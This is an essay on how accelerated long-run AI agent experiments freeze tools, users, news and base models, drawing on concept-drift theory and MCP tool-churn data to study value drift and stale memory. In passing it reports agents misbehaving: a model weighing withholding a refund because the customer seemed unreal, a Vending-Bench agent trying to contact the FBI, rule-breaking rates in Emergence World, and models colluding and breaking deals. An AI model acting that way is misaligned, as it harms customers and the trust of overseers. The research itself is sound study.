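# Slow real-world change that accelerated AI agent experiments leave out

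## What does an accelerated agent experiment hold still?

An accelerated run puts an AI agent through weeks or months of simulated use in hours or days. Researchers use these experiments to look for problems that may appear only after long use, such as a gradual change in the agent's values. In most of them, the simulated calendar may advance by half a year, but the agent's tools, the people it serves, the news and the language model behind it stay as they were on the first day. The agent is therefore tested in a frozen world, unlike the changing one in which every deployed agent works.

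### Agents, memory and values

An agent is a program built around a language model, called its base model. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest agent as a loop in which the model reads the task and what has happened so far, calls a tool (for example, to send an email or look up a price), reads the result and calls the next tool.

The base model retains nothing between calls. It works only from the text that the program sends it, and that text has a size limit, which was the last 30,000 tokens (word fragments) in most of Backlund and Petersson's runs. Developers therefore add persistent memory, meaning notes, logs, skills or records that the agent keeps between sessions and rereads later. In Vending-Bench, this memory consists of a scratchpad, a table of named values and a store of texts that the agent can search by meaning.

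Newer agents also rewrite what they have stored. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys designs that replace a detailed episode with a short summary, or turn a series of successes into a general rule. The paper notes that an error in such a store spreads beyond one answer because later summaries build on it. A record can also become a stale memory, meaning it was correct when the agent wrote it but is wrong three months later.

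Value drift is a lasting change in what an agent prioritises or is willing to do, not in its skill or knowledge. A purchasing agent that learns which supplier delivers on Tuesdays has gained knowledge. If it used to weigh price against working conditions and now looks only at price, its values have drifted, even if it is saving more money than ever. Measuring drift means comparing an agent's later values with its earlier ones. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) does this for simulated personas, using their first two conversations as the starting point. Under the stricter of its two criteria, the paper reports drift in 1.9% of personas for the steadiest base model and 6.4% for the least steady.

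Memory could shift an agent's values or help keep them stable. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, put preferences such as cost-consciousness or impatience into agents' memories, then gave the agents tasks to which those preferences were irrelevant. The preferences affected the settings of tool calls in all eight models tested, with degradation rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. They refined their 105 scenarios as a stress test, so the rates don't show how often this happens in an ordinary office. The survey *From Storage to Experience* (2026) instead treats memory as a remedy, because agents that plan step by step tend to lose sight of their overall objective, and a goal written down in memory can keep them on course.

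### Half a year in two days

A hypothetical office purchasing assistant handles 100 interactions a week. An interaction is one task or conversation, such as an order for printer paper or a question about a late delivery. Over 26 weeks, the assistant handles 2,600 interactions and keeps notes on suppliers, prices and what colleagues like. An accelerated run puts a copy of the assistant through 2,600 interactions in two days, or about one every 66 seconds.

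Researchers accelerate agent experiments partly because nobody wants to wait six months for a result, by which time the company may have moved to another base model. Being able to repeat the experiment matters at least as much. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times in their simulated vending business, which starts with $500. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best performer of early 2025, ended with an average net worth of about $2,218, but its worst run ended at $476. A single live trial could have produced either result. Lukas Petersson, whose company Andon Labs also has agents running a real café, shop and radio stations, makes this point in a conference talk, AI Engineer's *Vending-Bench* (2026). When one of the radio agents played a song associated with Nazi marches, the team knew that the failure was possible but not how common it was, because it could not run enormous numbers of equivalent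 stations. Simulation allows those repeats, but it can also affect how a model reasons about its choices. In one simulated run, a model considered withholding a refund on the grounds that the customer was not real.

What the two-day rerun loses is whatever would have happened around the assistant in the meantime. Suppose its real half-year includes these events:

- In week 6 the main supplier replaces its ordering system. The new one drops the field for delivery notes and adds a catalogue of safety equipment.
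- In week 11 the office manager, who cared mostly about cost, leaves. The successor cares mostly about quality.
- In week 15 newspapers report forced labour at the factory that makes the company's office chairs. Within a month most staff regard buying from it as unacceptable, though nobody has changed the written purchasing policy.
- In week 20 the company replaces the assistant's base model with a newer one and leaves the notes in place. This is a model swap.

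So tools, users, news and norms, and the base model have all changed, whereas in the frozen version they all stay the same. Such changes are ordinary in live deployments. Anthropic gave Claudius, the shopkeeping agent in its Project Vend, a customer-records system and better inventory tools for the project's second phase, and Andon Labs changed the base model that runs its café. Changes that the assistant causes in its users, such as staff forgetting how to compare prices because it always does so for them, don't count as outside change.

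### What existing set-ups let move

It would be too strong to say that long-run experiments leave all of this out.

Vending-Bench is the clearest case of compressed time. An agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. The longest-lasting model reached 222 simulated days, and most runs took 5 to 10 hours of real time. Sales vary with the weekday, the month and the weather, but the simulation generates three numbers for each product (how sensitive buyers are to price, a reference price and a base level of sales) and then stores them for reuse. The agent can also search the web, and the simulated suppliers' replies draw on real data about those firms. But only a few hours pass in the real world while months pass in the simulation, so even this live information barely changes during a run.

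The successor has harsher trading conditions. Epoch AI, in *Vending-Bench 2*, describes a full simulated year with adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. An agent can face all these trading problems with the same tools and base model it had on day one. The format is still used with much newer models. Vending Times, in *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), reported on a simulated year with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. *AutoVend* (2026), a later vending simulation, lists online shops, a cross-border seller and a supermarket among the businesses that other teams have simulated.

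EcoGym shows the difference between a world that moves and a world whose rules move. Hu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *EcoGym*, give agents 365 simulated days in one of three small economies, with four or five types of action in each. In the retail economy, the base demand for a group of products on day *t* is

Base × (1 + Amp × sin(2π*t*/*T* + φ)),

where Amp is the size of the seasonal swing, *T* the length of the cycle in days and φ its starting point. The agent never sees this formula and has to infer the pattern from sales. Demand differs from day to day, but the four parameters don't, and with *T* between 30 and 90 days the curve repeats roughly four to twelve times in the year. A note about the season that was right in one cycle will be right again in the next, so the seasons alone can never turn a good note into a permanently stale one. Hu and colleagues also pinned dated versions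 of the commercial base models wherever they could, precisely because vendors' rolling updates cause "model drift". For a benchmark that is good practice. It also removes one of the things that happen to a real agent.

*Emergence World* goes furthest towards an open environment. Emergence AI introduces it as a way to let agents run "continuously, in a shared environment with real-world signals, for weeks". Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five parallel towns of ten agents each for 15 days, with live New York weather, news feeds and internet access. Agents could propose and vote in new tools, though only two entered the registry across all five towns. Each agent kept the same base model throughout. The run was not accelerated. The town's clock follows New York's, and Akkil and colleagues give the length as 15 "real-time" days when they compare the run with earlier simulations, though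 elsewhere they call the same period simulated time. They acknowledge that the live signals prevent anyone from cleanly tracing the agents' long-run behaviour to any one internal cause. Researchers can switch the signals off to make runs repeatable, which is a strong reason to hold the outside world fixed.

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) reports on a real deployment rather than a simulation. One agent worked for one operator over 23 days, 19 of them operating days, with real email and the real web. Nearly everything around it changed. The deployment used seven base models, Brady adjusted the safety thresholds, and the agent lost one tool after identifying it as a security hole. With one instance, one user and so many simultaneous changes, it's impossible to isolate the effect of any one change, and Brady calls the evidence illustrative.

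In Springdrift, the agent's confidence in a stored fact halves every 30 days by default. Over the purchasing assistant's real half-year, confidence in a fact from the first day would fall to about 1.5% of its original level. In a two-day rerun that still used the computer's real clock, it would stay at about 95%. An accelerated run can therefore freeze the agent's forgetting as well as its surroundings, unless the experimenters connect the memory to the simulated date.

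*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) has the most closed set-up in this area, a simulation with no scripted outside events. It projects a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6%, a relative drop of 42%, between stable and drifted groups of cooperating agents. Rath modelled 847 workflows of 5 to 1,847 interactions, standing for 3 to 18 months of use, and used the "behavioral characteristics" of GPT-4 and two Claude models rather than records of deployed agents, so it would be a mistake to quote the 42% as something that happens to agents in the field. The simulation also mostly tracks competence and consistency, not values.

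| Set-up | Time covered | What it holds fixed | What it lets move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson | Up to 222 simulated days; most runs take 5–10 hours | Tools, base model, each product's price sensitivity, reference price and base sales | Weekday, month and weather effects; stock and cash; supplier emails |
| EcoGym, Hu and colleagues | 365 simulated days | A small set of actions, hidden market rules, dated model versions where available | Repeating seasonal demand, random noise, job offers that expire |
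| Emergence World, Akkil and colleagues | 15 real days | Base models, roles, starting population, starting tool catalogue | Live weather, news and internet; tools and laws that agents add |
| Springdrift, Brady | 23 real days | One instance, one operator | Real dates, email and web; base models, safety thresholds, tools |
| Agent Drift, Rath | 3–18 months, modelled | Modelled base-model behaviour, task specifications; no outside events | The agents' interaction history and modelled behaviour |

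The two projects that allowed real outside change ran in real time, one for about two weeks and the other for about three. The accelerated projects that cover half a year or more include changes in weather and season, but little else from the four kinds of change in the assistant's half-year.

Tests of agent memory come closer to an exception. *BeliefShift* (2026) criticises the standard ones for assuming that a fact stays true indefinitely once a user states it. In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) avoids that assumption by writing the timeline of a fictional user's life before any conversation exists and giving every fact a period during which it holds. Spencer found no such periods in any of nine other benchmarks. They are worth having in a long test, because the memory design that did best after three weeks of history had lost much of its early material by week nine (recall fell from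 96% to 72%), and another design matched or beat it for all six simulated users. Still, only the user's circumstances change in this corpus. The same model answers the questions throughout, and the questions test recall.

### Hidden drift or exaggerated drift

Does any of this matter for values? It could, and the error could run in either direction.

Holding the world still might hide drift in an agent's priorities. Suppose the purchasing assistant notes in week 3 that this office always wants the cheapest option. That is true for paper and pens, which are all anyone orders in the rerun, so the note does no visible harm in 2,600 interactions. In the real half-year, the new ordering system brings in safety equipment, and the assistant picks the cheapest protective gloves. Its priorities had shifted weeks before, but no earlier task could have shown it. This is more than a guess, because Dabas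 and colleagues' agents misapplied stored preferences in just this way once those preferences no longer suited the task.

The rerun could exaggerate drift because nothing interrupts the assistant. It buys cheaply, records the purchase as a success, reads the record and buys more cheaply still. Rath proposes this sort of loop, in which an agent's outputs become its later inputs, as one cause of drift. In the office, a new manager with other priorities or a newspaper story about the chair factory might break the loop. Vending-Bench has produced related spirals. In one Claude 3.5 Sonnet run, the model tried to stock goods that had not yet arrived, declared the business closed, and attempted to contact the FBI when the $2 daily fee kept coming out of its account. Backlund and Petersson found that models rarely recover from such episodes. The model lost coherence rather than changing its values,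 but a colleague might have ended the episode by mentioning the delivery date.

Some evidence suggests that an agent's surroundings can change its conduct a lot. In Emergence World, agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast broke explicit rules in 4.6% of their actions when all their neighbours ran on the same model, and in 0.4% when they lived among a mixture of models. These figures compare one representative run from each of two towns, rather than one agent before and after a change, so they don't show which way a frozen world would bias a measurement of drift. Testing that would require running the same agent twice from the same starting memory, once with the world held still and once with it changing. Akkil and colleagues' platform can hold the weather and news still or let them change, but their study varied only the base models.

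## How is slow change measured, and why does its speed matter?

Anyone comparing an agent's performance in an unchanging world and a changing one has to decide how much the second world should change, and how fast. Machine-learning researchers have studied a simpler version of this problem since the early 1990s, mostly with programs that sort inputs into categories. They call such change concept drift, and have developed measures of it and theorems about how much past data a learner should keep. Most of this work applies to agents with written memories only by analogy, but its simple arithmetic is enough to show how testing in an unchanging world can mislead someone choosing a memory design.

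### What counts as drift

A classifier receives an input *X* and has to produce a label *Y*. For a spam filter, *X* is an email and *Y* is "spam" or "not spam". The joint distribution Pₜ(*X*, *Y*) gives the probability, at time *t*, of meeting each combination of input and correct label. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, define concept drift between times *t* and *u* as

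Pₜ(*X*, *Y*) ≠ Pᵤ(*X*, *Y*).

The joint distribution is the product of P(*X*), how often each input arrives, and P(*Y* | *X*), how likely each label is to be correct for a given input. Real drift is a change in P(*Y* | *X*), so that the same input now has a different right answer. Virtual drift is a change in P(*X*) alone. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) illustrates real drift with a model that infers illnesses from symptoms. When a new strain appears, the same symptoms point to a different disease. The paper's example of virtual drift is a weather model trained on autumn data that starts to receive winter data. P(*X*) and P(*Y* | *X*) often change together.

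Virtual drift can increase a learning program's error even though every right answer stays the same. Webb and colleagues tested this with artificial data streams in which five attributes, each with three possible values, determined the label. At step 100,000 they changed only how often each combination of values appeared, and error jumped for most of the 13 standard learning programs they tested. For one common type of decision tree, though, error a million steps later was lower with a large shift than without one in 126 pairs of streams, and higher in 75. This is probably because combinations that had been too rare to learn from became common. Similarly, an assistant that handles only paper and pens can't learn to handle other items if its world never changes.

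Drift also differs in how it unfolds. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, use four names:

- Abrupt drift replaces the old distribution at a single moment.
- Gradual drift is a period in which some inputs come from the old distribution and some from the new, with the new one becoming more common.
- Incremental drift moves smoothly through states in between.
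- Recurring drift brings an old distribution back, as the seasonal demand in EcoGym does.

The names aren't standard. Webb and colleagues call the mixture of old and new "probabilistic drift", and use "gradual" for any transition whose speed stays below some limit. The difference between a mixture and a smooth passage strongly affects whether a learner can keep up.

### The purchasing office as a drifting distribution

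A spam filter has one right answer for each email, but the purchasing assistant usually doesn't, because three different chairs might all be fine. *Y* therefore still has to be defined for the purchasing assistant.

One workable choice is to include the proposed action in the input. *X* is then a situation together with an action, such as "buy the $90 chair for the meeting room", and *Y* is whether the people the assistant serves would accept that action on that date. This allows several actions to be right at once, and P(*Y* | *X*) can take any value between 0 and 1 when colleagues disagree. *Y* is also a fact about the office rather than the assistant, so changes in the assistant's values can be measured against changes in the world.

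Outcomes, such as whether somebody returned the chair, can substitute for judgements and are easier to record. But they may arrive weeks late, and they miss every objection that nobody voiced. If neither judgements nor outcomes exist, Webb and colleagues' definition can be used, because it needs no labels and compares the distribution of everything that reaches the learner. This comparison can detect new kinds of request, but not that an old kind of request now deserves a different answer.

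With acceptance as the label, the events in the assistant's half-year are different kinds of drift. The new ordering system in week 6 causes abrupt, mixed drift. It is virtual because orders for safety equipment start to arrive, and real because the old way of filling in a delivery note stops working.

The change of manager in week 11 is abrupt too, but whether it is real or virtual drift depends on what the experimenters let the agent see. If requests don't name the manager, it is real drift, since the $90 chair used to pass and now doesn't. It is virtual drift if every request names the manager who will approve it, because the right answer for a given manager and chair never changed, and only the manager named in the requests did. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, use the term "hidden context" for an influence that the recorded data leave out,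 as the manager is in the first case.

*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal et al., 2026) sorts drift by its cause, because the same change in P(*X*, *Y*) can call for different responses. In one example, doctors give a treatment mostly to severely ill patients. If the share of severe cases changes, the link between treatment and recovery in the records changes too, although the drug works exactly as before. The assistant's note that cheap orders win approval could be a similar correlation, produced by one manager's preferences.

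The forced-labour report arrives abruptly in week 15, but the norm that follows it is gradual in the strict sense, because colleagues change their minds at different times and the assistant meets a shifting mixture of old and new views. Barboza and colleagues would call the change structural drift, in which something that had no effect on the outcome begins to have one. Their example is a new tax that starts to influence demand, and in the office a supplier's labour record starts to influence approval.

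The model swap in week 20 changes the program that reads the notes. The same requests arrive and the same purchases are acceptable, so the swap isn't concept drift, and none of the measures of drift in the world will detect it.

### Magnitude, duration, path length and rate

Webb and colleagues define four quantities for describing change, because the word "gradual" doesn't specify size or speed. All except duration depend on a distance between the distributions at two times, written here as dist(*t*, *u*). Researchers can choose the distance measure that suits their data.

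- Magnitude is dist(*t*, *u*), the distance between the start and the end.
- Duration is *u* − *t*.
- Path length is the total distance covered on the way. Cut the period into *n* equal slices at times *t*₀, *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ, and path length is the limit of Σ dist(*t*ₖ, *t*ₖ₊₁), summed over all the slices, as *n* grows without bound.
- Rate at time *t* is the limit of *n* × dist(*t* − 1/(2*n*), *t* + 1/(2*n*)) as *n* grows. The average rate over a period is path length divided by duration.

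Suppose that safety equipment makes up none of the assistant's orders in week 6, climbs steadily to 20% by week 16, and falls back to 10% by week 26. Total variation, the largest difference between an event's probabilities under two distributions, is a convenient distance here. The magnitude is 0.10 and the path length is 0.30. Over the 20 weeks, the average rate is 0.015 a week, or 0.00015 per interaction at 100 interactions a week. Comparing only weeks 6 and 26 would capture a third of the movement.

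Webb and colleagues warn that researchers usually cannot estimate real distributions well enough to calculate these numbers at every moment. But the designers of an accelerated run can know the simulated world's path length exactly, because they write that world.

The rate of change also depends on the unit of time. Compressing 26 weeks into two days keeps the magnitude and path length of the change the same but raises its rate per real hour 91-fold. The rate per interaction stays the same if all 2,600 interactions remain. For an agent that learns from its interactions, the interaction is the natural unit of time because each one brings new evidence. An agent whose memory fades with calendar time, as Springdrift's does, also needs the simulated date.

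### How much of the past should an agent keep?

A learner in a changing world has to discard outdated knowledge while keeping what is still true. Bayram and colleagues call this the stability–plasticity dilemma. A simple version has an exact solution.

Suppose the assistant uses only its last *r* interactions to learn what the office accepts. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) splits the resulting error into two parts.

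Sampling error comes from having too few examples. It is about √(*v*/*r*), where *v* measures the complexity of what the assistant has to learn. This measure, the VC dimension, is the largest number of cases that the candidate rules can label in every possible way. A rule with one adjustable threshold, such as "accept anything under a certain price", has *v* = 1. Quadrupling the number of interactions halves this error.

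Drift error comes from examples that are out of date. If the distribution moves by at most *D* from one interaction to the next, then the oldest of the last *r* interactions comes from a distribution at most about *rD* away from today's. Adding the two parts gives

error(*r*) ≈ √(*v*/*r*) + *rD*.

A longer memory shrinks the first term and inflates the second. The best *r* is where the slope is zero:

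−½ √*v* × *r*^(−3/2) + *D* = 0, so *r* = (*v*/4*D*²)^(1/3).

At the best window, the sampling error is twice the drift error, and the total error is 3*rD*, or about 1.9 × (*vD*)^(1/3). The best window is proportional to (*v*/*D*²)^(1/3). If the world drifts ten times as fast, the best window shrinks by a factor of 4.6 and the smallest achievable error roughly doubles.

Measurements of real users make a rate of *D* = 0.0001 plausible for the assistant. With that rate, *v* = 1, and the theorem's unknown constants set to 1, the best window is about 292 interactions, or just under three weeks.

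| | Keep the last 292 interactions | Keep all 2,600 |
|---|---|---|
| Changing office (*D* = 0.0001) | 0.059 + 0.029 = 0.088 | 0.020 + 0.260 = 0.280 |
| Frozen office (*D* = 0) | 0.059 | 0.020 |

A developer who compares the two memory policies in a frozen world will pick the one that keeps everything, but once the office starts to change, that policy's error bound is more than three times the other's. Repeating the frozen test would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

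This depends quite a lot on the guess for *D*, but there is room for error. Keeping everything beats the 292-interaction window only if the drift is slower than about 0.000017 per interaction, a sixth of the assumed rate. The drift term is also pessimistic, since it treats every stored interaction as if it were as old as the oldest. With steady drift, the average one is half as old. Halving the term moves the best window to 464 interactions and its bound to 0.070, still below the bound of about 0.15 for keeping everything. A harder learning problem, with *v* = 10, has a best window of about 630 and a bound of 0.19, also below the 0.32 for keeping everything.

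The error bound also depends on the quality of the feedback. Hanneke, Kanade and Yang (2015), in *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept*, analyse learners whose labels always agree with some rule in the set under consideration. Leaving out logarithms and constants, the sampling error then falls as *v*/*r*, which is much faster. The best window drops to 100 interactions and the bound to 0.02. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, summarise the general results. The best possible error scales as (*vD*)^(1/2) with consistent labels, and the best possible excess error scales as (*vD*)^(1/3) when labels can be wrong in arbitrary ways. An office full of colleagues who contradict each other is probably closer to this second case. The paper gives language models as a current example of drift, since developers train them on old snapshots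 of text and users then need up-to-date news, facts and programming interfaces.

These results are worst-case bounds, so 0.088 doesn't predict how often the assistant will get an order wrong. Matching lower bounds show that the exponents can't be improved in general. The theorems also assume independent samples, but when a colleague orders a chair, complains about it and orders another, the three interactions are related and provide less information than three independent ones would. A base model starts with a lot of information about offices, so it may need far fewer examples than a learner that starts from nothing.

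The error here is tracking error, meaning how far the assistant's picture of the office lags behind the office itself. It differs from value drift, which is a change in the assistant's own priorities. If the new manager wants quality and the assistant keeps buying the cheapest option because of its old notes, its tracking error is high, although its priorities may not have changed. An assistant could also track each new manager perfectly because it has no stable priorities of its own.

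### Three ways to compress half a year

An experimenter who wants to compress the half-year into two days can hold the world fixed, or keep all 2,600 interactions and the natural drift per interaction. A smaller run might keep only a tenth of the interactions but the same total change, which raises *D* to 0.001.

| Compression | Interactions | Drift per interaction | Best window | Bound at best window | Bound if the agent keeps everything |
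|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the world | 2,600 | 0 | All 2,600 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Keep interactions and drift rate | 2,600 | 0.0001 | 292 (2.9 simulated weeks) | 0.088 | 0.28 |
| Keep a tenth of the interactions and all the change | 260 | 0.001 | 63 (6.3 simulated weeks) | 0.19 | 0.32 |

Only the run that keeps both the interactions and the drift rate reproduces the real office's trade-off. That run also costs the most, because someone has to pay for every interaction.

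In the thinned run, a limited window still beats keeping everything, as it does in the real office. But theRun makes the task look harder than it is, because the assistant has a tenth of the evidence about the same amount of change. The best window is also more than twice as long in simulated time as in the real office, so a developer who copied the six-week window into the deployed assistant would leave it with too many stale notes. In general, thinning a run by a factor *c* multiplies both the lowest error and the best window in simulated weeks by *c*^(1/3).

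An experiment that runs 260 interactions at the natural drift rate covers only about two and a half weeks of change. Because 260 is less than 292, keeping everything is still the best policy when the experiment ends. The experimenters would conclude that old notes do no harm, which is correct for that period, but the experiment is too short to show whether they do harm later.

Thinning can also remove a change entirely. Hinder and colleagues point out that two samples from the same source over the same period can differ in whether they show any drift, if one was taken at a higher rate. Webb and colleagues describe "blip drift", such as a one-day sale that disrupts an online shop's figures. If the assistant handles 20 interactions a day, a one-day supplier failure affects 20 interactions in the full run and two in the thinned one. An experimenter who randomly selects which interactions to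 keep might miss the failure completely.

### One jump is not many small steps

Another way to save effort is to switch the simulated office once, halfway through, from its first state to its last. If the drift would have gone steadily in one direction, the magnitude and path length are both still 0.26, but the learning problem is different.

After a single switch, an assistant that discards its older notes can learn from 1,300 interactions that are all current, so its bound falls to 1/√1,300, or 0.028, by the end of the run. Under steady drift the bound never falls below 0.088, because part of any long record is always out of date. But for a while after the single switch, the assistant has almost no current evidence, which doesn't happen under steady drift. A memory design could therefore do well under one kind of change and badly under the other.

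A learner can also adapt to a large change in small steps when it couldn't do so all at once. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, gave image classifiers labelled examples from a starting period and only unlabelled examples after that. Each classifier adapted by self-training, in which it labels the new images and then retrains on its own labels. Most of those labels are right after a small shift, so the retrained classifier is ready for the next one, but after a large shift too many are wrong for retraining to work.

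One of their datasets consists of portraits of American high-school seniors, which the program had to sort by gender. Trained on pictures from 1905 to 1935, it scored 98% on that period and 75% on pictures from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later pictures raised the score to 77%, and working through the years in order raised it to 84%. The effect was much larger for handwritten digits that start nearly upright and end up rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Self-training directly on the most rotated digits gave 33.0% accuracy, and working through the rotations in order gave 87.9%. When Kumar and colleagues pooled all the unlabelled digits and ignored their order, accuracy was only 38.0%, so most of the improvement came from the order rather than the extra images.

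A slow transition doesn't always help. In another version, Kumar and colleagues moved from upright to turned digits over 20 stages by raising the share of fully turned ones, with nothing at the angles in between. Accuracy was 33.5%, about the same as for the direct jump. Hinder and colleagues call this kind of change gradual drift, as distinct from the incremental drift that did help. Likewise, if the designers of a simulated office introduce a new norm by raising the share of simulated staff who hold it, an assistant that needs intermediate cases to learn from won't find any.

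Small steps also have a drawback, because each round of self-training can add errors that the next round treats as correct. Kumar and colleagues prove that the loss grows at most in proportion to the number of rounds when nothing drifts. They also construct a worst case with drift, in which the loss doubles every two steps, so a starting loss of 0.01 reaches 0.5 within 14 steps.

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, later proved a bound in which errors add up instead of multiplying. Apart from a smaller term, the bound is the starting error plus terms of order *T*Δ and *T*/√*n*, where *T* is the number of steps, Δ the average distance between neighbouring stages and *n* the number of examples in each stage. The product *T*Δ is the length of the path, so detours reduce accuracy even when the world ends up in the same place. The other term grows with every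 step because the program learns each stage from a limited sample. Together, the two terms imply that the best number of steps is more than one but fewer than the maximum possible. Even a few steps may help a lot. In *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026), adapting to digits rotated by 60 degrees was easier through a single intermediate stage than directly. A stage near 30 degrees worked best, but its exact position mattered less than having a stage at all.

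An agent that uses old notes to interpret a new situation, and then writes down its interpretation, is doing something close to self-training. This is only an analogy, since the agent's base model isn't being retrained and users sometimes correct the agent. If the analogy holds, a run in which the world stays frozen could understate how quickly self-written notes go wrong, and a run in which the world changes in one big jump could miss an agent's ability to adapt step by step.

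### Why slow drift is hard to notice

In the office, nobody tells the assistant what *D* is. It has to work out from its own records whether the world has moved.

Suppose the assistant compares its latest *r* interactions with the *r* before them. Under steady drift, the two blocks differ by about *rD*, with random noise of about 1/√*r*. If the assistant waits until the difference is three times the noise, it needs blocks of about 965 interactions, or 1,930 in total. That takes 19 weeks, during which the office moves by 0.19. The same test would detect a single jump of 0.26 about 133 interactions after it happened. In the thinned run with 260 interactions, detecting the steady version of the change would take 416 interactions, more than the whole run contains.

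Mazzetto and Upfal's procedure for choosing a window without knowing *D* has the same difficulty. It starts with the most recent interaction and keeps doubling the window while the shorter and longer windows agree to within four times the sampling error. Mazzetto and Upfal prove that the result is within a constant factor of the best possible choice, a strong guarantee for very long streams. But with sampling error again set at 1/√*r*, the procedure would not detect the assistant's drift until it had 4,096 interactions, about 41 weeks' worth. At the end of the half-year it would still keep 2,048 interactions, the same number as in the frozen office. Over this period, even a memory designed to forget would therefore behave the same with or without the drift. A lower threshold would detect drift sooner but raise more false alarms.

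Experiments with drift detectors show similar problems. In *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026), a study of radio networks, the detection delay depended on how sharply the pattern of use changed, not on how large the change was. The detector missed the change entirely in 22% of runs in one scenario and 26% in another. *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022) reports an example in which standard methods detected the start of a gradual change late and then signalled its end while it was still under way.

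Detection can be faster. In *Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes from execution traces* (2020), a method for company workflow records needed about 100 cases on average to detect a gradual drift, and up to 400 for the kinds of change it detected least reliably. The assistant handles 100 interactions in a week. But the researchers had inserted distinct changes into the workflow, and a new step in a process is easier to detect than a slow shift in what people want.

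Khan and Sadaoui note that a large window can miss rapid drift and a small one can miss gradual change. They tested 15 methods, with a window of 50 samples, on streams that included gradual transitions 1,000 samples wide. Programs that retrained only when one of the 11 stand-alone detectors raised an alarm averaged at best 0.60 on these gradual streams, where guessing would score 0.5. A method that maintains many decision trees and keeps replacing the weak ones averaged 0.94. Part of that gap comes from having many trees instead of one, but the result still suggests that constant small updates can work better than waiting for an alarm.

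All these methods need a signal to monitor. Detectors that monitor errors need quick feedback, as Bayram and colleagues point out, and the assistant may not learn for weeks that a purchase was a mistake. Detectors that monitor incoming data don't need feedback, but they can raise an alarm over a harmless change, such as a rush of orders for greeting cards in December. They would also miss the most serious change in the assistant's half-year. After the forced-labour report, colleagues may keep asking for office chairs as often and in the same words, and change only how they react to the chairs that arrive. If the simulated colleagues still react as they did on the first day, the assistant has no way to detect this change.

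## How quickly do an agent's tools change, and what do old memories then do?

Tool changes are probably the easiest changes in an agent's world to observe, because developers publish numbered versions of their software and anyone can test whether a service still responds. In 2026, several research groups measured how often agents' tools change, and others changed the tools themselves to see how agents would cope. Most worryingly, in some experiments agents that remembered an old version of a tool did far worse than agents with no experience.

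### From a working call to a stale memory

One program uses another through an API (application programming interface), the set of requests that the second program accepts. To place an order, the purchasing assistant sends the supplier's system a request containing an item, a quantity and an address. The assistant's base model has no access to the supplier's code, so it works from a tool schema, a machine-readable list of the fields a request may contain and the type of value each field takes.

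Most of the recent studies use tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024 as a common format for connecting models to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools in this format. As Kim and Kang (2026) describe in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, the software running the agent requests a list of tools from the server and gives the model each tool's name, description and schema. The model responds with the name of a tool and values for its fields, and the server carries out the call. The server's developer can change any of the tool definitions, even in the middle of a session.

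This exchange doesn't update the agent's own notes. Suppose the assistant wrote in week 2 that an order needs an item, a quantity and a delivery note. In week 6, the supplier's new system drops the delivery-note field. The model receives the new schema, but its old note still lists three fields. If the new system rejects a request that includes the dropped field, the assistant gets an error and can correct its note. If the system ignores the field, the order goes through, but the driver doesn't get the instruction to use the back door, and the assistant records another success.

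A call's effect can also change while every field stays the same. When a request leaves out the privacy setting, version 1.4 of GitHub's MCP server creates a private code repository, but version 1.3 creates a public one. Kim and Kang confirmed this by running both. An agent that learned to omit the setting on version 1.4 would publish its code if an administrator later went back to version 1.3.

### How fast tools change

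Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, tested 1,869 remote MCP servers every week for three months. In week 1, 72.7% of them worked, and in week 12, 52.0% did. If the decline was steady, a fraction *s* of the working servers survived each week, so

0.727 × *s*¹¹ = 0.520, which gives *s* ≈ 0.970.

That is a loss of about 3% a week, or a half-life of nearly 23 weeks. At this rate, about 55% of the servers that worked at the start of the purchasing assistant's half-year would stop working by the end. In a two-day rerun connected to the same live servers, fewer than 1% would stop working. An accelerated run therefore includes almost none of this change, even when it uses live tools.

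The 23-week half-life assumes steady decay, which there is good reason to doubt over longer periods. In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) followed the official MCP registry, a public list of servers, for 89 days. On a typical day, 1.47% of entries changed. Compounding that rate predicts that 36% of entries will have changed after 30 days, but only 11.9% had, because the same servers kept changing. The busiest 5% produced 61% of all changes, and three-quarters of the servers with enough observations never changed. Liu and colleagues counted working servers directly, so their 11-week figure doesn't contain this error. But if the most fragile servers failed first, the rest will last longer than the half-life implies.

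An agent that uses many servers can see frequent changes even if each server changes slowly. If the assistant used ten servers picked at random from Bharti's registry, and they changed independently, there would be about a 72% chance that at least one entry would change within 30 days.

A server that stops working usually produces an error, so its failure is easier to notice than a change to a tool. Liu and colleagues examined tool changes across 9,273 published versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and deprecated another 22.1%, for a total of 54.6%. These figures can't be converted to a weekly rate because each server's history covers a different length of time.

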